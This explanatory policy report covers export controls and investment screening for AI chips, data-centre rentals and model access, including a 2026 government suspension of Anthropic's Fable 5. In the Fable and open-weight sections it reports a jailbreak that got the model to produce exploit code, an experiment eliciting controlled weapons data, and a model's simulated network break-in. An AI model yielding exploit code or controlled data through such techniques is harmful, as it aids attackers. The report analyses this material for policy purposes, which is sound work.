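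BIS anticipated that a customer's use could be spread across several buildings to get around the limit, so an operator must add up the computing power a Chinese customer uses across all "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The summary of the rule refers sometimes to "an entity" and sometimes to "companies", so an operator with several small Chinese tenants would be wise to add their use together as well. The law firm suggests that companies consider commenting on both the limit and the method of adding up computing power.

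### An operator with two sites

Suppose an operator has its head office in Kuala Lumpur, one data centre in Johor and another on the Indonesian island of Batam. A software company in Shenzhen rents 500 H100s in Johor and 300 in Batam.

| Arrangement | H100s | Combined TPP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor alone | 500 | 7,916,000 | no |
| Batam alone | 300 | 4,749,600 | no |
| Both sites, linked | 800 | 12,665,600 | yes |
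| Both sites, linked, smaller contract | 757 | 11,984,824 | no |

If the two sites run as separate businesses with separate networks, the operator needs no licence for this customer. If it moves jobs between them to balance the load, they are probably linked, and it needs one. It can then apply for a licence, take 43 chips away from the customer, or, as Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider, separate the part of its network that serves Chinese customers. Separating the sites would waste some capacity, because idle chips in Batam could no longer run jobs from Johor when that site is busy.

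The Shenzhen company could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because training needs fast links between chips. But it could easily split up the work of answering users' questions, because a chatbot can send each request to whichever site is free. Each operator would see only its own share, so only someone who collected records from all of them would discover the total. The control is therefore much stronger against training than against running finished models.

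If the Shenzhen company was already using all 800 chips before 19 November, the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A disputed application can take longer than that to resolve. The threat of losing future deliveries is weak against an operator that has finished building.

Officials review applications case by case, so they could attach conditions. For example, a licence could let the Shenzhen company stay at 800 chips if the operator reported its use every quarter, though BIS has not published any such terms.

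### The exemption for recommender systems

The operator would not need a licence if the Shenzhen company used the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Garekar's examples of businesses that could benefit are Sea, a Singaporean company that runs an online shopping site, and TikTok's local operations.

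The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it is hard to police. The same chip can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within hours, and the two kinds of software have become more alike as recommender systems have adopted the architecture behind chatbots. An operator usually can't see what a customer is running, and many customers pay for that privacy. The operator could ask for a written promise, or look for patterns of power use and network traffic that suggest a long training run, but neither would reliably catch a customer that set out to mislead it.

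### Licences for five countries

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The exemption for companies with an American head office or parent makes some sense for enforcement, because BIS can fine an American parent for what its subsidiary does in Johor. But Garekar describes the result as a two-tier market in which local and other foreign operators need licences that Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not.

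The exemption does not apply to the data-centre control. If an American cloud company in Johor rented 800 H100s to the Shenzhen company, it would need a licence for that service, just as its Malaysian competitor would.

BIS warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it lists import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system as possible consequences. It could also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them. Import restrictions would be the most unusual step, because they would punish a country's other exporters, such as furniture makers, for the government's failure to supervise data centres. BIS has not defined toleration, and a government may fail to stop evasion because it does not know who has the chips.

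### The dispute over earlier rentals

The rule also makes claims about whether data centres acted lawfully when they rented chips to Chinese companies in the past. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". The claims matter because the penalty for an unlicensed export can be twice the value of the transaction, and some of these data centres hold chips worth billions of dollars.

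The disagreement is probably about what "for" means. Since 2023 a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they are for a company headquartered in China. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 chips because a Chinese company had signed a contract to use all of them for five years. The operator owned the chips, but one could say they were for the Chinese company. If so, the supplier needed a licence from the start, and the November rule only clarified an existing duty.

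Operators can reply that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had treated rented computing as a service since 2009. They can also point to its guidance of 31 May 2026, which repeated the headquarters test but added that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop what they were doing (BIS, 2026). An operator could fairly have read that as permission to keep its Chinese customers.

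The operators have the better argument where many customers shared a facility and came and went. BIS has a stronger case where an operator built a site for a single Chinese tenant, especially if the tenant helped pay for the chips or chose them. But the government's decision to write a new rule, with a deadline for existing services, makes it harder to argue that all these rentals were already illegal.

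### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's government responded by offering to cooperate and asking for continued supply. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said it would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Teo met Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, on 17 November, and the two governments agreed to work out practical arrangements for this access (CNA, 2026, *Arrangements in place to continue access to advanced US chips amid cutback*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was prepared to help American officials check how companies deploy the chips. He said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore only pass through it, and that Singapore could manage the effects of tighter rules (CNA, 2026, *Singapore prepared to facilitate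 US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*).

Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rules and said Malaysia would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once the requirements were clear. Johari also wanted Washington to explain how the rules applied to services for third parties, and said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips. Malaysian companies had similar questions, and The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for guidance and support with the licensing requirements.

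On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. He told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that American investigators gave it little help with its inquiries into suspected chip diversion, despite repeated requests. The United States is threatening countries that tolerate evasion, but American agencies and companies hold much of the information needed to detect it. Giving Malaysia the list would be an easy way to find out whether it intends to act.

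Malaysia's cooperation also has limits. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and producing chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Anwar was speaking mainly about chip factories, so his position does not directly conflict with a rule on data centres. But a government that welcomes Chinese investors will find it awkward to investigate their tenants on America's behalf. According to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026), by 6 December Anwar had asked Johari and another minister to assess the restrictions' effect, and called the matter quite worrying but under control for now.

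### Investigating the customer

To comply, a data centre has to find out who its customers are, who owns or controls them, whether they resell capacity, and how many chips they use at once. If it relies on the exemption for recommender systems, it also has to find out what they run. Banks have long had similar duties to identify customers and their owners, but most cloud companies have not. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, so checking that a customer is registered in Singapore and has a valid credit card is not enough.

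This is already a conduct rule, because it governs how a foreign company runs its data centre. BIS had imposed customer checks before, but mainly as terms of a licence or an approval scheme. For example, Chinese buyers of the H200 must screen their remote users. The November rule extends the duty to operators that have never applied for a licence and may never need one, including a Malaysian company that bought all its chips before the rule existed. BIS can do this because the chips remain subject to American law wherever they are.

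The duty also produces records that a safety regulator would want, because knowing which customers use more than 757 H100s at once shows roughly who could be training a large model. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, said on 1 December that Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" (The Business Times' *US ‘impressed’ with Singapore’s export control cooperation* (2026)). Such a standard could in principle cover how tenants test their models as well as who they are. Under the November rule, operators have no reason to ask about testing, and their simplest way to comply is to turn away large Chinese customers, including those that are careful about safety.

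## Control of AI models and of access to them

A company that can't rent enough chips to train a model can pay to use one that someone else has trained. Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks an American developer's model to check some code. The model runs in a data centre in Virginia, which receives the prompt and sends back a few paragraphs of text. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that an export control might cover here: the model's weights, which never leave Virginia; access, which is the programmer's use of the running model; and outputs, which are the text sent back. American export law was written for goods and technical information. It fits weights and some outputs fairly well, but it is a poor fit for access, which the US government restricted in June 2026.

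### ECCN 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091, the only entry on the American control list written for model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence, and BIS set a presumption of denial for every application, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). A licence exception let companies from the United States and its close allies move weights among the top-tier countries.

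An H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed, a typical rate in large training runs, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 20,000 of them would need nearly five months to reach the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, judging by its published size and training data, or about a thirtieth of the threshold. The threshold counts the computing used in training and does not measure what a model can do. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers and retain much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing.

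BIS exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open ones, since it saw no point in restricting models that anyone could match by downloading an open one. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* treated a data centre abroad like a foreign chip factory, so a model trained there could fall under US law because of the equipment used to train it.

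The entry would also have narrowed the rental gap. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that BIS presumed some cloud services for Chinese developers would lead to an unlicensed export of weights, which in effect restricted those services. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, a related warning sign for American cloud companies is a foreign firm's US subsidiary ordering the training of an advanced model and then asking for the weights.

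No one had to comply with these requirements, because BIS shelved the entry with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The government therefore had no list entry in effect to apply when it first restricted an AI model a year later.

### Eighteen days in June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide what score would make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Trump expressly denied that the order authorised any "mandatory governmental licensing,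 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use it.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, the private notice the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote (News Times, 2026, quoting Bloomberg). The requirement covered any foreign national anywhere, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the danger.

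Such letters usually concern sales to particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that Commerce has often used them to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking machines to named Chinese firms, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. This cut off the programmer in Toronto, but also Americans in Texas, whose access the letter did not restrict.

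David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI whom Rozenshtein quotes, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that Sacks said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only when it refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported.

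Anthropic replied on the day of the letter, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

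The later account contains a bigger concession than the earlier one, since working exploit code is more serious than a list of known flaws. But the comparison with other models is Anthropic's best point, and the government has published nothing to rebut it. If a Chinese model could do the same work, cutting off access to Fable kept little from China. The government's choice of target also raised suspicion, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year.

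Lutnick began to lift the restriction on 26 June by exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5, the less protected model, therefore came back first. Officials could vet a short list of organisations, but had to rely on the safeguards to restrain the general public. The government ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

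### Whether a reply is an export

To justify the letter, the Commerce Department needed to show that export law covers AI models, that using a model counts as an export, and that some provision allows a worldwide licence requirement.

The regulations cover "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Model weights could reasonably qualify. But Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable was necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for widely disseminated software. That argument looks weak, because the public could use Fable but not copy it.

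The second step was harder. An export normally means sending an item abroad. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But when the Toronto programmer receives a reply, the weights have not moved, and the programmer has seen neither them nor the model's source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. Its advisory opinions on cloud services, which had left rented computing uncontrolled, also suggest that the reply is not an export.

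The department's best answer concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

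The analogy doesn't help users in Toronto, because sending object code across a border is an ordinary export of software. The distillation argument is also too broad. A rival can learn something from almost any reply, so even a recipe or a translated letter would count as part of an export. Officials worried about distillation could more sensibly restrict customers who send millions of systematic queries.

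Lutnick cited two provisions for the licence requirement itself. One, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for concern about such services, but finds no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreign person regardless of country. Officials could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian customer. BIS reasoned similarly in 2022, when it controlled chip sales to a whole country because it couldn't identify the military buyers there. Extending that reasoning to every country would remove nearly all the limits that Congress and BIS wrote into the provision.

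The other provision was ECRA's power over emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress allowed interim controls under it, including by private notice to a company, but only for technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed that process. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need one. That may be right about the letters BIS usually sends, but it does not address the process required for emerging technologies.

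Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that Congress would have little need to give BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle a dispute over whether it exists. BIS's conduct may be better evidence. When it restricted rented computing power in November 2026, it based the restriction on how the chips were used and did not claim that remote access is itself an export.

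Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional route that was open to the department: the 0Y521 series, a holding category that lets BIS control an unlisted item quickly by publishing a description of it. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial images. A published entry would have shown every developer which abilities worried the government, but it would not have settled whether access to a model is an export.

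Emergency sanctions law applies more easily to services, and the Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from that law, and a model's replies arguably qualify. The constitutional right to free speech might also limit any of these approaches. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that this right probably does not protect model weights, but that restricting access to a model would be a prior restraint (a ban on expression before it takes place), which American courts seldom permit.

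A court nearly had to consider some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). Among other things, it argued that the department had exceeded its powers under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). On the published arguments, the claim that use of a model is an export looks weaker than the claim that weights are technology. But the government can make both claims again, because no court has rejected either.

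### Control of single outputs

Some replies are much easier to treat as exports. If the Toronto programmer asks for the design of a controlled radar component and the model supplies it, technical information has crossed the border, and it does not matter that a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this argument for both the EAR and the State Department's weapons rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

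The article reports an experiment in which Law Reform Institute researchers, working with a specialist in weapons classification, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weaponry. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The researchers used no jailbreaks, so a determined user could probably have got more. They built nothing from the answers, so the experiment does not show that the information would work.

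The developer is probably the exporter in such a case, because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards to apply. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked its model. Published information is exempt, and much of what a model writes repeats public sources. But a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no one has published, and a private answer to one customer is not a publication.

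Compliance is close to impossible at scale. An expert may need hours to classify a single technical document, and whether it can be shared also depends on the reader's nationality and location, which users can misstate. A developer that blocked every topic on the control lists would have to refuse ordinary questions about aircraft, electronics and manufacturing. The article therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere that account for what foreign models already provide. It also suggests that developers adopt the logs, screening and access plans that defence contractors already use to cover foreign staff, who may use unreleased models without the public safeguards.

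Controls on outputs would at least restrict only the harmful ones. The developer would block radar designs, and the Toronto programmer could go on checking code. Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, so it also stopped foreigners from using it for harmless work.

### Safety rules without published criteria

The June order changed how a developer ran its model, as a conduct rule is meant to do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but that also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how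 many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it.

The June letter put pressure on an American seller, whereas a chip licence gives a foreign buyer a reason to meet American conditions. Because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones, a rule about foreigners took away its whole market for the two models. Compliance also brought a quick reward, but in some of the chip cases buyers could meet the terms and still lose access.

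But the episode did not show other developers what they had to do. The four House members asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had tested other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. A company can't design safeguards to meet a rule without those answers. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that officials can suspend a flagship product "under criteria the public has never seen", and calls for legislation. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

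OpenAI had received no public order, but at the government's request it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order of 2 June had become an involuntary approval system. Kessler's July testimony supports that reading. According to S&P Global, he told the committee that companies now know BIS can restrict the spread of their models if they avoid the voluntary route.

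The administration said in early August that it had finished the framework (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but it did not publish the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unanswered questions, such as which models the framework covers and whether a developer may also share a model with foreign governments.

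There is a fair case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn what officials consider dangerous. Those reasons don't justify hiding deadlines, the consequences of failing or the means of appeal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, draws a comparison with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but under published articles of the AI Act.

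### GPS, Galileo and the incentive to build substitutes

Foreign users learned in June that they could lose access to an American model overnight. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had set back allies' cyber defences. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. They also note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

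Competitors soon advertised alternatives. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and promoted it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana offered a model "without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats all three as responses to the order. For at least the first two, only the marketing can have been a response, because training a competitive model takes longer than a day or two.

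They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June. Low prices explain it better than fear of US government action, though the shutdown gave customers another reason to switch.

Governments have previously built substitutes for American technology that the United States could cut off. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until 2000 it deliberately blurred the civilian signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres. It could also deny the signal to a region in wartime. The European Commission proposed an independent system, Galileo, in 1999, largely to end this dependence. The United States stopped blurring the signal in May 2000, but European governments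 still approved Galileo's development in 2002. The United States could still restrict the signal, and Anthropic's foreign customers may similarly worry that they could lose access to Fable again, even though it has been restored.

Galileo is a less encouraging example of how fast a substitute can arrive. It began offering services in December 2016, more than 14 years after that approval, and has cost Europe about €10 billion. Most phones now combine its signals with those of GPS, so Europe gained a backup without displacing the American system.

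Losing access to AI is harder to insure against in this way, because a leading model is out of date within months, while a navigation satellite works for more than a decade. If the cost of training a leading model keeps growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, it will be between 32 and about 525 times as high after five years. RUSI mentions a British industrial coalition that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" and new European Commission proposals for more computing capacity. Such projects might produce useful models, but they are unlikely to keep up with the leading American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper form of independence, in which states run models on their own hardware, keep open-weight models in reserve, pool resources with neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access.

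### Encryption and open weights

Open-weight models are a good backup because no government can switch them off. In the 1990s the United States tried to control strong encryption software, which anyone could also copy, and regulated it as a weapon until 1996.

The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of its key. American browser companies sold foreign customers versions with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values, while Americans could get 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations to break a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to buy elsewhere. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

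Copying also defeated the controls directly. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years but filed no charges. MIT Press meanwhile published the source code as a printed book, which the controls did not cover and readers abroad could scan. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code was protected speech, but the full court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a review, and let people publish source code online if they notified officials.

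Published weights spread as encryption software did, and BIS accepted this in 2025 when it exempted them from ECCN 4E091. But few organisations can train a leading model, whereas a competent mathematician could write an encryption program from a textbook. Unpublished weights are therefore much easier to control than encryption was, provided the developer can prevent theft.

Running a large model also takes hardware, which, unlike the model's weights, cannot be copied. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, they fill 1,400 gigabytes, so an operator needs at least ten H200s just to hold them. Chip controls can limit how many users such a model serves, but a Chinese company may, without a licence, rent up to 757 H200s from an operator, far more than the ten needed to hold K3.

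Safeguards are harder still to impose on an open model. Anthropic's classifier works because every request passes through computers that Anthropic controls, whereas someone who downloads an open model can leave such a filter out. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the break-in as evidence that closed models are no longer the only ones capable of this.

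A government could still require developers to get a licence before releasing weights. In the United States, that would mean narrowing the exclusion for published technology, and Mark and Scher also class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. The requirement would mainly bind American developers, but Chinese companies make the leading open models. Whether those models stay available depends more on the Chinese government, which has proposed its own export limits. If Anthropic's tests were right, a foreign user who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have got the disputed exploit code from Kimi K2.7, which the American order did not cover.

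## Other national security powers over AI companies and suppliers

Export controls apply when something leaves the country. American officials also have powers over foreign investment in AI companies, American investment in Chinese ones, the goods firms import and the suppliers government agencies use. Britain and the European Union screen investment too. Governments can use most of these powers to stop a deal, and a few also let them set requirements for how a company operates, sometimes for years.

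### Foreign money in AI companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreigner control of an American business. It can also review a smaller stake in a company with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the stake brings a board seat, access to technical information or a say in important decisions. Most filings are voluntary. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains that the committee's power to call in a deal never expires, which gives companies a good reason to file.

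The parties to a deal can file a short declaration or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, often followed by a 45-day investigation. Reed Smith's *CFIUS annual report for 2025* (2026) counts 140 declarations and 207 notices in 2025, and MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High* reports that 114 of the notices led to investigations. CFIUS can clear a deal, clear it on conditions or refer it to the president, who alone can forbid it. Congress barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in 2014 a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned wind-farm company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to answer it.

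CFIUS can change a deal without forbidding it. In 2024 its review of G42's investment in Cerebras, an American designer of AI chips, delayed Cerebras's initial public offering. The companies changed G42's stake to non-voting shares, and CFIUS cleared the investment in March 2025.

CFIUS can also require a mitigation agreement, a contract with the government that sets continuing duties. A chip designer might have to keep a foreign shareholder's staff away from its designs, appoint a government-approved security officer, and pay an outside auditor. The penalty for a breach can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* counts five civil penalties and 79 site visits in 2024.

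These agreements come close to being conduct rules, but they cover few deals. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) reports that CFIUS adopted mitigation measures or conditions on 25 notices in 2025, or about 12 per cent, and on the same number in 2024. Deals that CFIUS cleared with mitigation, a narrower count, fell from 35 of 239 notices in 2023 to 16 of 209 in 2024. Dechert points out that this fall began before President Trump's investment policy of February 2025, which aims to replace open-ended agreements for investors from adversary countries with steps that a company can finish by a fixed date. Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that more parties abandoned their deals in 2025, some for security reasons.

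Software is especially hard to supervise under an agreement with CFIUS. In 2022 TikTok offered CFIUS a draft under which the American company Oracle would have inspected its source code and monitored its data flows. Officials rejected it, partly because they doubted that anyone could check about two billion lines of code. An agreement about how a developer trains its models would be similarly hard to enforce unless it covered things an auditor can inspect, such as test reports or records of who can access the weights.

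A mitigation agreement must also address a risk that the deal creates. CFIUS could require a developer to protect its model weights from a foreign shareholder, but it would struggle to justify requiring tests of whether the model helps people build biological weapons, because that danger exists regardless of who owns the shares. CFIUS does not review developers that have only American investors.

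Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in a sensitive field such as AI, and the deal has no legal effect without approval. A minister can block the deal, undo it or attach conditions. The minister can also review purchases of assets and intellectual property in which no company changes hands. In July 2022, the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor, which processes images on the chip itself, to a company in Beijing. The losing party can ask a court to review a decision, but judges have given ministers wide latitude.

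The European Union leaves decisions about blocking foreign investments to its member states. Under a 2019 regulation, they tell one another and the European Commission about the deals they screen, and the Commission can give an opinion but cannot block a deal. Some members had no screening law, so in December 2025 the EU's institutions agreed on a replacement regulation that would make every member screen investments in fields including AI and semiconductors. National governments can already block deals, as Germany did in November 2022 when it stopped a Chinese-owned Swedish company from buying a chip factory in Dortmund. A blocked buyer can challenge the decision in the national courts.

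### American money in Chinese AI

Since January 2025, Treasury rules have also limited American investment in Chinese companies that work on chips, quantum technology or AI. The theory is that American investors bring contacts and management skill as well as money. Americans may not invest in such a company if it is developing an AI model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations. Between 10^23 and 10^25, the investment is allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing. The ban also covers models meant exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, regardless of how much computation their training used.

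DeepSeek's V3 falls between the two thresholds. Based on that model alone, an American fund could have bought shares in DeepSeek but would have had to report the purchase. If DeepSeek had trained a model with a little over three times as much computing, the fund could not have bought them.

Investors decide for themselves whether the rules apply and do not need advance approval. The Treasury can later fine them or force them to sell, and they can challenge those decisions in federal court. In 2025, according to press reports, the Treasury questioned the venture capital firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, a company with Chinese founders that builds AI agents. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules did not apply because Manus built its product on other companies' models. If they were right, a threshold on training excludes companies that build on others' models,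 which make up a large part of the AI industry.

The rules rested on an executive order until December 2025, when Congress put the programme into statute in the annual defence bill. A future president can therefore no longer end it by revoking an order. The new law adds supercomputing and hypersonic weapons, extends the restrictions to Russia, Iran and a few other countries, and gives the Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new regulations. The programme still only bans investments or requires them to be reported, so a Chinese company can't earn American investment by testing its models well.

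### Foreign technology in American networks

A 2019 executive order on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) lets the Commerce Department forbid Americans to buy or use certain foreign digital products. The power applies when a company subject to the jurisdiction of China, Russia or another named adversary designs, makes or supplies a product that poses an "undue or unacceptable" risk. The Commerce Secretary can act against a single transaction after giving the parties 30 days to respond, or can allow it on conditions. The secretary can also write a rule for a whole class of products. Companies can sue under ordinary administrative law.

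The department's January 2025 rule on connected cars shows how far the power extends. From model year 2027, a German carmaker, for example, may not sell cars in the United States that use automated-driving software written in Shenzhen, and from model year 2030 it may not sell cars there that use a Chinese modem. It must also trace its suppliers and certify each year that it complies. A carmaker under Chinese control may not sell connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if it builds them in Ohio. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill of 8 December 2026 would write a ban on Chinese vehicles into law until at least 2042.

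An AI model is much harder to exclude than a car because an American start-up can download Alibaba's Qwen without it passing through customs, and the start-up's customers may never learn which model it uses. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published joint findings that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. The committee compared these models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which spread through rural America before Congress paid billions of dollars to remove it. It recommended, among other things, building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running.

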